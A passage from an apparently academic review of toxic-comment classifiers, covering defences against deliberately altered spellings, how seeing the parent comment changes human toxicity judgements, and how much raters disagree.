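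The most accurate of the three classifiers tested had an F1 of 0.95 on unaltered Korean sentences and 0.54 on altered ones when it was trained on unaltered text. When it was trained on altered sentences instead, it scored 0.96 on unaltered sentences and 0.90 on altered ones. The other two also improved on altered text, and their scores on unaltered text did not fall.

This result is much better than the retrained GPT-4o-mini's, possibly because of the composition of the data. The Korean set contains an altered neutral sentence for every altered toxic one, so alteration alone does not predict toxicity. The set is also far larger, with 5,505 training items. But the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the 0.90 applies only to the kinds of edit the classifier was trained on.

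Three native speakers restored 500 of the altered sentences to normal spelling with little trouble, scoring 82 out of 100 for character overlap with the originals. GPT-4.1 scored 53 when given five examples, and the best of three smaller models trained for the task scored 40. The three smaller models did worse on 144 reviews altered by real users, scoring 22 to 31, so the rules used to alter the sentences do not cover all the changes people make.

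### Cleaning up the text first

The most direct defence is to undo the edit before the text reaches the classifier. For look-alike characters, replacing them with ordinary letters works well. Rusert and colleagues found that an attack using such characters lowered recognition by 37 points on average, but by only 7 after this step. The replacement is easy because a public table lists the letter each character represents.

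Misspellings are harder to undo because a spelling corrector has to guess the intended word. In tests by Le and colleagues, adding a corrector lowered the success rate by about 15 points for TextBugger but only 7.5 for the collected spellings. With the corrector and two kinds of character clean-up, the attacks still succeeded 66% and 74% of the time. Correctors rely on lists of common errors and a maximum number of changed letters, and a user can always exceed that maximum by repeating a letter.

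These figures come only from toxic texts, so they don't measure errors on harmless ones. A corrector can create a false positive by changing a rare surname into an insult. It can also remove evidence of hostility by changing "democRATs" to "democrats".

Another approach leaves the text as it is and trains a network to use the surrounding words to produce nearly the same internal numbers for a damaged word as for the intact one. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) tested such a denoising network against altered characters and against distracting words added to a comment. The network held up better against altered characters, while a BERT classifier did well against distracting words. Combining the two was the most robust option when a text contained both, but a platform would then have to run two networks on every comment.

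### Training on altered text

Adversarial training can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. Bespalov and colleagues retrained their tweet classifier on ToxicTrap's output, and the attack's success rate fell from 72% to 11%, while macro-F1 on unaltered tweets stayed at about 0.74. Le and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on spellings collected from a separate set of news comments. Attacks with other collected spellings then succeeded 30% to 41% of the time, down from 71% to 82%.

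Defences vary in how much they reduce performance on unaltered text. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* reports that adversarial training made classifiers more robust in general but less accurate on clean text. When Bespalov and colleagues trained on the output of five attacks at once, the macro-F1 on unaltered tweets fell from 0.73 to 0.69.

Faulty labels could make that problem worse. If the program replaces a slur with "child" and the sentence keeps its toxic label, training pushes the classifier to treat "child" as a sign of abuse. Automatic checks miss some of these sentences, so developers who use adversarial training have a practical reason to have people check a sample of the altered texts.

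### Switching off parts of the network

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for a way to reduce classifiers' mistakes on altered text without retraining. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, components that determine how much each word piece draws on the others. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured whether the model made fewer of these mistakes. They then switched off the two heads that seemed to do the most harm.

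They did this with networks trained on Jigsaw comments and on ToxiGen, a collection of GPT-3-generated statements about 13 minority groups. The attack that produced the altered texts had full access to each network's internals. The table gives the accuracy of the RoBERTa networks, in percent, alongside the results of two kinds of retraining.

| Defence | Jigsaw, unaltered | Jigsaw, altered | ToxiGen, unaltered | ToxiGen, altered |
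|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 0.0 | 86.2 | 0.0 |
| Two heads switched off | 93.9 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 29.8 |
| Training with shifted word numbers | 94.9 | 69.0 | 86.9 | 38.7 |
| Training on altered texts | 83.6 | 59.1 | 86.5 | 58.9 |

"Shifted word numbers" means that training slightly changes the numbers that represent the words, in the direction that most increases the network's errors, without producing any altered text. The method's 69.0% accuracy on Jigsaw is the best from ten rounds of training. It came after the first round, and accuracy fell to 12.4% after the second.

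On Jigsaw, switching off two heads gained 73 points and lost 0.6, but the gain is measured from a 0% baseline that results from how the researchers chose the test set. The attack tried to alter 7,400 comments and fooled the unprotected network on 2,415 of them, and the researchers tested only on those 2,415. On all 7,400 attacked comments, the unprotected network would have been right roughly 62% of the time.

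More importantly, at least 1,832 of those 2,415 texts (76%) were harmless comments that the attack had made the network flag, since only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic. In one published example of this error, changing "USA" to "us" made a network flag a complaint about the immigration system. A repair that made the network less likely to flag any comment would do well on this test without recognising any disguised abuse.

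Furniturewala and Zubiaga also measured the effect with different shares of toxic texts, which makes it possible to check. If switching off the heads corrects a share *a* of the altered toxic texts and a share *b* of the altered harmless ones, the overall gain with a toxic share *r* should be

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

On Jigsaw, the gain was 87.1 points when 10% of the texts were toxic and 9.9 points when 90% were. Solving for the two unknowns gives *b* ≈ 97% and *a* ≈ 0.3%, which predict a gain of 48.5 points for an even mix, close to the measured 48.6. The repair therefore corrected almost every harmless comment and almost none of the toxic ones.

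The same calculation for unaltered comments suggests that switching off the two heads reduced the share of toxic comments the network recognised by about 41 percentage points. The overall loss was only 0.6 points because 92% of the comments in that test were harmless. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that these heads detect the toxic class, so switching them off seems unlikely to help catch more abuse.

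On ToxiGen, by the same calculation, the method did correct about 40% of the altered toxic statements and 26% of the altered harmless ones for RoBERTa. But training on altered texts was twice as effective overall and did not worsen results on unaltered statements. In both collections, the altered texts were designed to fool the original network, so the results don't show how well the repaired network would handle a new attack.

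### From one kind of edit to the next

Users can invent edits that a platform has not prepared for. Kang and colleagues tested this with nine kinds of edit. Six insert, repeat, swap, remove, replace or mask characters, one uses abbreviations, and two surround the comment with distracting or authoritative-sounding text. Perspective's accuracy on the edited comments averaged 65%, about a quarter below its result on unaltered comments. It ranged from 77% with inserted characters to 51% with abbreviations, which is about as good as guessing.

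The researchers then trained a BERT classifier on one kind of edit at a time and tested it on the others. It did well on the kind it was trained on and worse on almost all the rest, with accuracy close to chance on many of them. Training on repeated letters, for example, apparently did little to help it handle abbreviations.

Le and colleagues found something similar with a classifier that uses the sound of each word instead of its spelling. Attacks with collected spellings, which mostly preserve the sound, succeeded against it only 2% to 15% of the time. Once the attack could also use TextBugger's edits, which often change the sound, it succeeded 86% of the time on the toxic comments and 92% on the personal attacks. The classifier then did no better than an ordinary BERT classifier, against which the attack succeeded 82% and 88% of the time.

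Bespalov and colleagues reported a more hopeful result. A classifier they trained on five other attacks also resisted ToxicTrap, which succeeded only 6% of the time. But ToxicTrap's edits were not new in kind. It uses synonyms and altered characters, which are standard in such attacks, and the researchers themselves suggest that the attacks share underlying patterns. Their result supports training on a wide mix of edits, but it is weaker evidence that such training protects against a kind of edit nobody has thought of yet.

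Kang and colleagues expected new kinds of edits to keep appearing, so they built ContiGuard to retrain the classifier each time one does. Retraining on a new kind can erase what a network learned about earlier ones, so the system keeps a few examples of each and trains the network to represent them much as it did before. It also uses a language model to infer the probable meaning of an altered comment, and gives the classifier that interpretation along with the comment.

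After training on all nine kinds of edit in turn, ContiGuard was 86.5% accurate, compared with 78.3% for a classifier retrained on each kind in turn without these measures. The simpler classifier's accuracy also ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the order of the edits. A classifier trained on all nine kinds at once, without the language model's help, reached 85.9%. Removing that help from ContiGuard lowered its accuracy to 82.0%, while removing the stored examples lowered it to 84.7%. Much of ContiGuard's advantage therefore comes from the language model, which can already interpret many altered words.

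Consulting a language model about every comment is slow. A version that uses the model only in training can process about 220 comments per second, and Kang and colleagues report that it still did well on the real users' edits in NoisyHate. It did better there after training on 20% to 60% of the laboratory examples than after training on all of them. The researchers attribute this to real users' edits being milder than the laboratory ones, so additional training on extreme edits can make a classifier worse at ordinary ones.

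Continual retraining also leaves a classifier exposed for a time whenever a new kind of edit appears. ContiGuard learned each kind from up to 2,584 labelled examples, though a fifth of that number was often enough. On a real platform, someone would first have to notice the new edit, then collect and label comments that use it.

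## Since 2020: how often the conversation changes the judgement

To judge some comments correctly, a program needs the conversation as well as the words. The defences against altered text all rest on the assumption that being able to read the words is enough. "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile on its own, but Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, imagine it as a harmless reply to someone asking for the title of a film.

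A classifier that receives only those four words has to give them a single verdict. Suppose they deserve the label "toxic" in a share *q* of the settings where people post them. Flagging them is then wrong in a share 1 − *q* of cases and letting them through is wrong in a share *q*, so the error rate is at least

min(*q*, 1 − *q*)

If the phrase is hostile in 80% of its uses, a text-only classifier makes the fewest errors by flagging it every time, and one flag in five is wrong. Across a whole forum, the lowest expected error rate for such a classifier is the average of this minimum over all texts, weighted by how often people post each one. More training data or a larger network can bring a classifier closer to that limit but can't lower it. Adding the parent comment to the input can lower it, because the classifier may then label the same four words differently after different parents.

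Nobody can measure the floor directly because most comments longer than a few words appear only once. Instead, researchers ask people to judge the same comment with and without the parent comment, and count how often the judgement changes.

### Thirteen comments out of 250

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, noted that nobody had published even basic figures on how often the conversation changes people's judgement of a comment. They gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the comment it replied to and the discussion's title. In each group, three workers judged every comment, and the majority decided the label.

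| | Toxic in context | Harmless in context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic alone | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Harmless alone | 9 | 230 | 239 |
| Total | 16 | 234 | 250 |

The label changed with context for 13 of the 250 comments, or 5.2%. The percentage is small mainly because 230 of the comments were judged harmless either way. Of the 16 comments that workers judged toxic in context, 9 had been judged harmless without it. A classifier that reproduced the text-only labels perfectly would agree with 94.8% of the labels given in context, but it would find only 7 of the 16 toxic comments, and 4 of its 11 flags would be wrong, for an F1 of 0.52.

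These proportions rest on very few comments, and chance could have produced many of the changes. When readers are evenly split over a comment, two panels of three readers reach opposite verdicts half the time, even if both panels see the same thing. If the sample had contained 26 such comments and no others that anyone found toxic, each panel would have labelled about 13 comments toxic, and the panels would have disagreed on about 13. The actual panels labelled 11 and 16 comments toxic and disagreed on 13.

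Readers were probably not that divided. The workers' agreement on 123 other Wikipedia comments was about 0.7, where 0 is chance, which is higher than it would be with so many even splits. But with only three raters, one vote can reverse a label, so the 5.2% probably includes some changes unrelated to context.

The direction of the change is also uncertain. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that the rise from 11 to 16 toxic comments is statistically significant. But if each of the 13 changed judgements were equally likely to go either way, they would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 4 about 27% of the time.

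Their larger collection gives better evidence of a rise in toxic labels when context is shown. Workers judged 10,000 random Wikipedia comments without context and 10,000 others with it, and labelled 59 toxic in the first set and 151 in the second. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the two sets contain different comments, so they can't be used to count how many individual verdicts changed.

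### Ten thousand news comments

Xenos and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2020 study, then used 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of discussions on news sites. Raters had already judged these comments without seeing the parent comments. Five new raters per comment judged them with the parent in view.

The majority label changed for 5.3% of the comments, almost exactly the earlier figure. The share of raters who called a comment toxic was the same with and without context for 66.1% of the comments, lower with context for 24.3% and higher for 9.6%. The researchers concluded that seeing the parent usually makes a comment seem less toxic.

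The unequal panels make the 24.3% and the 9.6% hard to interpret. According to Xenos and colleagues, ten people rated each comment in the original archive. If three of the ten call a comment toxic, a panel of five can't produce the same share, because its scores come only in steps of 20%. Chance causes further differences. If one reader in ten finds a comment toxic, with or without the parent, the two panels will give it exactly the same score only 27% of the time. Its score will appear to fall in context 41% of the time and to rise 32% of the time, even though the parent has no effect.

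Falls outnumber rises in this example because a panel of ten is more likely than a panel of five to include someone who objects. For comments that hardly anyone finds toxic, the ratio of falls to rises approaches two to one. The measured ratio was about two and a half to one, so panel size could account for much of the apparent fall, but not all.

However, many of the original panels may have been smaller. *"You" Is Not Toxic*, which uses 1.25 million comments from the same archive, reports that 66% of them had four raters. With four original raters against five, the same example gives 32% falls and 29% rises, so panel size would no longer explain why falls were so much more common.

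At least some of the changes make sense. One comment asked another user whether they were "just revealing your innate bigotry and racism". When raters saw it alone, 70% called it toxic, but none did when they also saw the parent comment. The parent comment said that a group of people had destroyed the environment in their own country and were now coming to do the same again.

Xenos and colleagues also trained a BERT network to predict, from the comment alone, how much seeing the parent comment would change its toxicity score. They collected new ratings in context for the 250 comments with the highest predictions and for 250 random ones. After allowing for the sampling error in each panel, they counted 99 of the selected comments and 43 of the random ones as sensitive to context. A platform could use such a network to decide when a moderator should read the parent. The network may partly have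 learned to find borderline comments, whose scores vary most from panel to panel. But raters also reported more often that the parent had helped them with the selected comments than with the random ones.

### Why the two studies disagree on direction

Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the 2020 study, but they found less toxicity in context, while the 2020 figures show more. Part of the disagreement may come from how common toxic comments are in each sample. Only comments labelled toxic when shown alone can lose the label in context, and just 11 of the 250 Wikipedia comments were. Of those 11, 4 lost the label (36%), while 9 of the other 239 gained it (3.8%).

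If those rates held everywhere, seeing the context would increase the number of toxic labels in any sample where fewer than about 9% of comments look toxic alone, and reduce it in any sample where more do. The 9% figure is rough because it depends on 13 comments. But context could raise the number of toxic labels on one site and lower it on another, even if readers react to it in the same way on both.

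In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, 7.6% of the news comments are toxic by majority vote. That is close to the balance point, so smaller differences between the studies could decide the direction. These include the size of the panels and an extra question in the Wikipedia experiment. In trials, workers who received several earlier comments had tended to ignore them, so Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked whether the parent was less, more or equally toxic. The question made workers read the parent, but it may also have made them look harder for toxicity.

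### Friendly swearing on Twitter

Context reduced the number of tweets labelled abusive by almost half in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021). Crowd workers judged 8,018 tweets that continued a conversation, in two rounds about three months apart. Both rounds drew on the same pool of workers, with three judging each tweet. They labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive when they saw each tweet alone, and 800 (10%) when they could also read the preceding tweets.

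Many of the tweets that lost the abusive label contained swearing. In one, the writer announces with a swear word that he is hanging up, playing along with the previous tweet's joke about making a call full of swearing. Without the previous tweet, this looks like an angry end to a phone call. The correlation between profanity and the abusive label was 0.77 when workers saw single tweets and 0.39 when they saw the conversation. A classifier trained on single-tweet labels therefore learns a much stronger link between swearing and abuse than people make when they can follow the exchange.

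Menini and colleagues also found that workers labelled a smaller share of tweets abusive as the conversation got longer, falling from 12% after one earlier tweet to 6% after six or more. Some of that decline did not come from reading more context, because even when workers saw the tweets alone, they labelled 14% abusive in the longest threads and 20% in the shortest. However, showing the context reduced the share proportionally more in the longest threads (56%) than in the shortest (42%).

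The sample may exaggerate the effect. The tweets came from an older collection, and by 2019 the researchers could retrieve only 38% of those labelled abusive, compared with 55% of the rest. Twitter had suspended some accounts, and some users had deleted their posts. Seriously abusive tweets were probably more likely to disappear than friendly swearing, which would leave the sample with too high a share of tweets that seem abusive only out of context.

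### Agreement and counter-speech on Reddit

Context can also reveal abuse that isn't apparent from the text alone. In *Introducing CAD* (the Contextual Abuse Dataset), Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) labelled about 25,000 posts and comments from 16 Reddit communities where they expected more abuse than usual. Trained annotators read each conversation from the beginning. Two of them judged every entry, discussed every disagreement with an expert, and recorded whether they had needed the earlier posts to decide.

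Annotators needed the earlier posts to judge 25% to 32% of the abusive entries, depending on the type of abuse. Sometimes the earlier posts showed who "they" referred to. In other cases the entry expressed support for someone else's abuse. "Go do it!" is harmless in most conversations, but not in reply to someone who has just written that they want to shoot members of some group.

The researchers trained a BERT network on the entries without their conversations. It detected 60.1% of the abuse against identity groups when annotators had relied on the entry alone, but only 25.3% when they had needed the earlier posts. The abuse in the two sets may also differ in other ways, so missing context may not explain the whole gap.

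Counter-speech depends on context even more, because it is defined by the hate it opposes. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments in which the parent or the reply contained a word from a list of hate terms. Separate groups of crowd workers labelled each reply as hate, counter-speech or neutral, one group seeing the parent comment and the other seeing only the reply. The researchers collected five judgements per reply in each condition and discarded those of the least reliable workers.

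The label changed for 38.3% of the replies. The table groups the replies by the class workers chose after reading the parent, and shows how other workers had labelled the same replies without seeing it.

| Label with the parent | Hate without it | Counter-speech without it | Neutral without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-speech | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

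Workers who saw only the reply recognised about a quarter of the counter-speech and mistook nearly a fifth of it for hate. For example, "You're a sick person" looked like hate until workers read the sexual insult it answered. Context also made some neutral-looking replies seem hateful, such as "A brick is more effective" after a comment about hitting a woman with a chair.

The abstract says that judgements changed for "most comments", but the figure is 38.3%. Many of these changes would make no difference to a moderator who only removes hate. The table and the overall frequency of each label together imply that roughly 21% of replies moved into or out of the hate class, and that most of the other changes were between neutral and counter-speech.

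### From 5% to 38%

These percentages differ partly because the studies divide by different totals. The 25% to 32% in the Contextual Abuse Dataset is a share of abusive entries, while the 5.2% from Wikipedia is a share of all comments. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) counted 1,410 entries in the Reddit dataset that annotators had marked as toxic because of their context. That is about a third of the toxic entries but 6% of all 23,417 entries in the version used. The table puts the results on the same basis.

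| Comments | Toxic alone | Toxic in context | Verdict depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Wikipedia comments | 4.4% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| News comments | – | – | 5.3% |
| Tweets in conversations | 18% | 10% | At least 8% |
| Reddit communities with more abuse | – | 18% | 6% |
| Reddit pairs found with hate words | About 25% | 28% | About 21% |

The figures in the last column still measure different things. The 8% for the tweets is a net fall, so the share whose label changed is higher if some tweets also gained the label. The 6% for the Reddit communities relies on annotators' reports of what context they needed, and leaves out harmless entries that would have looked abusive on their own.

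Most of the remaining variation is consistent with differences in how the researchers chose their comments. Random Wikipedia comments are usually so clearly harmless that no parent comment would change the judgement. Searching for hate words finds insults, replies to insults and people quoting insults, and readers often need to know who is answering whom to judge them. Twitter adds many short messages between people who know each other. The task also matters, since whether a comment is counter-speech depends by definition on its parent comment.

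A reasonable estimate is therefore that the parent comment changes the judgement on about 5% of ordinary comments, though some of those changes are random differences between panels. The estimate is poor for the comments moderators see, which are mostly ones that someone reported or a classifier flagged and so resemble the samples with more abuse.

### Classifiers that receive the parent comment

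Giving classifiers the context that can change human verdicts has produced only small and inconsistent gains. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several networks on their 20,000 comments, with and without the parent comment, and tested them against labels given in context. BERT's AUC was 73% to 76% without the parent and 73% to 75% with it. They also ran Perspective on the parent and the comment joined into one text. This raised its AUC from 79% to 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

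This is weak evidence that the parent comment is useless. The set labelled in context contains only 151 toxic comments, so each network trained on at most about 90 of them and was tested on about 30. Few of those would have depended on the parent, so the networks had almost no examples from which to learn to use it. Even if a network did learn, the improvement would be hard to detect. If 5% of comments need the parent and the network uses it correctly for a third of them, accuracy rises by less than two percentage points.

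Xenos and colleagues therefore looked separately at the comments whose scores had changed. Giving Perspective the parent along with the comment brought its score closer to the raters' judgement only where the two panels' scores differed by at least 0.2. Even on those comments, its error was larger than on the others, and it grew with the difference between the panels. Perspective was trained on labels from raters who judged comments in isolation, so those labels were least reliable for the comments most affected by context.

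Yu and colleagues' networks had more context-dependent examples to learn from, and they did slightly better with the parent. Adding it raised a RoBERTa network's average F1 over the three classes from 0.58 to 0.61. With additional training data, the best results were 0.61 without the parent and 0.64 with it. Yu and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their tests compare every network with the simplest text-only one. The significant results therefore combine the effects of the parent and the extra data, and adding the parent alone did not produce a significant improvement.

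Menini and colleagues found that BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.89 on single tweets and about 0.76 on tweets with context. The drop remained when both versions had the same number of abusive examples. The labels changed along with the input, so the drop does not mean that reading the conversation made BERT worse. The in-context labels are harder to predict from swear words. The researchers did not test a text-only network on those labels, a comparison that would have shown whether the conversation helped.

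Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen made that comparison in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (November 2026). Their 7,388 pairs of English and Danish posts have labels for whether the reply is hateful, whether it is constructive and whether it agrees with its parent post. They trained four multilingual networks twice, once on the reply alone and once on both posts. The best average F1 over the three tasks was 81.6% without the parent and 82.0% with it. The table gives the F1 for the hateful class and for the agreement task.

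| Network | Hateful, reply only | Hateful, with parent | Agreement, reply only | Agreement, with parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| mmBERT-base | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Including the parent message improved hate detection for one network and worsened it for three. The validation set had only about 1,500 pairs, with perhaps 230 hateful replies, so the smaller differences may be noise.

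The agreement scores suggest that the networks made little use of the parent post. Whether a reply agrees with another post depends on that post by definition, yet including it in the input raised the scores by at most two points. The reply's wording was apparently enough to predict agreement most of the time. If the networks couldn't use the parent well even for this task, their results on hate are weak evidence of how much the parent could help a better model.

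Gains have been larger on test sets with many replies whose meaning depends on the conversation, such as the final round of the game that Dinan and colleagues ran in 2019. Large language models can follow a conversation much better than these networks, but *"You" Is Not Toxic* found that including the parent comment made one of Anthropic's Claude Haiku's systematic errors worse.

### Threads in six languages

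*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, June 2026) presents a collection of Reddit threads in English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch about major events, such as the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. Three fluent speakers per language read each comment within its thread, which was typically about five comments long. If they found the comment toxic for more than its wording, they wrote down what it implied and about whom. The test set has just under 3,000 comments, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled another 125,000 for training.

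GPT-4o, which also read the threads, averaged an F1 of 0.77 at deciding whether a comment was potentially toxic, compared with 0.50 for guessing according to how common each answer was. A smaller network trained on GPT-4o's labels reached 0.67. At identifying replies that argue against the previous comment, GPT-4o scored 0.88, but guessing scored 0.85 because such replies are rare. People also found these replies difficult to identify, and the annotators' agreement on them was only 0.19, compared with 0.42 on toxicity.

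GPT-4o had more trouble explaining what a comment implied. The researchers examined 47 English comments that the annotators agreed had a toxic implication. GPT-4o's description matched at least one annotator's exactly for 10 comments and closely for 13. The model described something else for 10 and found no implication in the other 14. Access to the thread was therefore not enough for GPT-4o to identify implications reliably, although newer models may do better.

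*ToxiREX* kept only the roughly 10% of threads that GPT-4o had classified as toxic, so comments that are toxic in ways GPT-4o fails to recognise are probably underrepresented. The results may therefore overstate how well GPT-4o performs. *ToxiREX* also gives no results for people or models that saw the comments without their threads, so it shows how hard it is to identify toxicity in context but not how much the context contributes.

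### What the parent comment leaves out

In all these experiments, context means earlier posts, but people also use other information to understand a remark, such as who is speaking. Xenos and colleagues mention a comedian who provokes an audience on purpose and a heckler whom the venue throws out. The two might use the same words, and the previous sentence would not show which of them was speaking.

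The speaker's identity matters most for reclaimed slurs. A greeting that contains one may follow a parent comment as uninformative as "just got home", in which case the parent doesn't help the classifier. If the greeting is harmless from some speakers and hostile from others, the classifier's error rate still can't fall below min(*q*, 1 − *q*), with *q* now measured over all the speakers who might post it after that parent. In a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, raters called fewer tweets offensive when they knew the writer's likely dialect or race, although they saw no earlier tweets.

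The Contextual Abuse Dataset doesn't fill this gap, because its annotators had to infer from the text whether a speaker belonged to the group that a slur targets. They marked 149 uses of slurs as not hateful, and the rules required them to base that label on the entry alone. The researchers did not look at anyone's profile, in order to protect users' privacy.

Communities also give phrases their own meanings. In the same dataset, users wrote "orange man bad" to mock people who oppose Donald Trump, although it looks like an attack on him. The annotators recognised this only after reviewing the data several times and discussing it. A rater who saw the comment and its parent for a few seconds would probably get it wrong, and the mistake would then become a human label. A post's meaning can also depend on a picture, a linked article or a recent event that everyone in the discussion knows about.

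Few datasets record this context. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) described the Contextual Abuse Dataset as the only high-quality dataset of abusive speech whose annotators saw full conversations. *CoSyn* (2023), which detects implicit hate, also uses a person's earlier posts, and its developers fetched the usernames and posting histories from Reddit separately. Fetching such data becomes harder when posts and accounts disappear, a problem Menini and colleagues encountered on Twitter.

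Information about speakers can also mislead a classifier. One trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweet dataset, for example, could learn to recognise a few prolific accounts instead of abuse. A platform that judged comments by their authors' histories would also be more likely to flag harmless comments from people with bad records and to miss abuse from people with clean ones.

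## Since 2021: readers who disagree about the same comment

Two people can read the same comment under the same parent comment and disagree about whether it is toxic. Most of the accuracy figures so far use the majority's judgment as the correct answer, so they measure how often a classifier agrees with the majority and don't account for the readers who disagreed.

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) measured how often readers disagree about the same comment in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings, and all five matched for only 15% of the comments. Of the comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", 72% had at least one rater who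 disagreed.

People probably agree more than this about ordinary comments. The researchers chose many comments with middling Perspective scores because a pilot had shown that people disagreed most about those. On the five-point scale, two raters also count as disagreeing if one chooses "slightly toxic" and the other "moderately toxic". The raters also saw no parent comments, which can change how toxic a comment seems, so some may have been imagining different conversations.

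### Experience and beliefs

Kumar and colleagues estimated how each trait of a rater changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. They were also higher for LGBTQ+ raters (1.64 times), people who had been targets of toxic comments (1.48 times) and parents (1.33 times), but lower for people who had seen others targeted (0.78 times).

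These effects are moderate. If a typical reader has a 25% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ reader has a 35% chance. The figures on past experience are less certain because raters reported that experience after the rating task, so the comments they had just read may have influenced their answers.

The model showed no significant difference between conservatives and liberals, but Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found one in *Annotators with Attitudes* when they separated posts by kind. In their first study, 641 American raters judged 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English and five with swearing. The raters then answered questions about their own beliefs. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with finding a post offensive. A dash means the correlation was not significant.

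| Rater's trait | Anti-Black posts | African American English | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.45 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | – | +0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | – | +0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | – | +0.11 |

Conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberal raters did, and the swearing more offensive. In a collection containing both kinds of post, these differences could cancel out, which may be why Kumar and colleagues found no overall effect.

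The strongest correlation is partly due to overlap between the questions and the posts. The questions on racist beliefs measured whether a rater denied racial inequality, and one of the five anti-Black posts says that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. Someone who agrees with that post will score high on the questions and is unlikely to find the post offensive. A classifier trained on that person's labels would still learn to treat such posts as acceptable.

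The second study was closer to how researchers usually collect labels. Six people from a pool of 173 rated each of the 571 posts: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. In this study, conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. However, these posts could also contain swearing or slurs, so a dislike of swearing may explain part of the difference. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how they rated this dialect in either study, which suggests that hiring more Black raters might not be enough to remove dialect bias from training data.

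Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings in the second study. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from people low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Perspective matched neither group well. The researchers call this comparison a pilot.

### Ten readers, six votes to four

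Suppose ten people rate a comment, and six call it toxic while four call it harmless. A classifier that flags the comment is scored as correct because it matches the majority label, but four of the ten readers disagree with it. If it let the comment through, six would disagree. On a collection of such comments, a classifier could have 100% accuracy even though 40% of readers disagreed with each verdict.

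Some of the four may have misread the comment or clicked the wrong button. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to separate such slips from stable opinions in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They used a Jigsaw collection of 1.8 million comments, in which some raters had judged the same comment more than once, giving about 100,000 repeat ratings. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers will differ when exactly one of them is a slip. The rate of self-contradiction is therefore

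*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

On comments about as divided as the one in the example, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is about 17.6%. If a share *t* of readers would usually call the comment toxic, the expected share of toxic votes is

*t*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *t*)*p*

Setting this to 0.6 gives *t* as about 65%, so the classifier that flags the comment contradicts the usual opinion of about 35% of readers instead of 40%. Slips therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement.

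Gordon and colleagues applied this correction to the whole collection and tested two classifiers against it, a hypothetical one that always gives the majority's verdict and a real neural network.

| Classifier | Judged against | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches the majority | Majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always matches the majority | Individual readers | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
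| Neural network | Majority labels | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Neural network | Individual readers | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The recall of 0.49 means that about half the time a reader considers a comment toxic, most other readers consider it harmless. Such disagreement is much rarer in other tasks. When the researchers repeated the test with a task where people identify objects in photographs, always matching the majority was 91% accurate.

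Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary program's results as the best any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy but not of AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks comments. A program that always gives the majority's verdict treats a comment that 40% of readers find toxic the same as one that none do. A program that predicted the share of votes would rank the first comment higher and could have an AUC above 0.73.

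The correction probably also leaves some slips in the data. For 577 comments, at least one rater had answered three or more times, so the researchers could use that rater's most frequent answer as a check. The correction moved accuracy only 27% of the way towards the figure based on those answers. A rater who wavers between two answers might also accept either verdict, and if so, counting one of them as a contradiction is too strict.

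### Whose votes to follow

Labeling each comment by majority vote minimizes the number of readers who disagree with the label, but the same people can be outvoted every time. Suppose a group makes up 10% of readers, and all of its members find a comment about them toxic, along with 30% of everyone else. Only 37% of readers find the comment toxic, so majority vote labels it "harmless".

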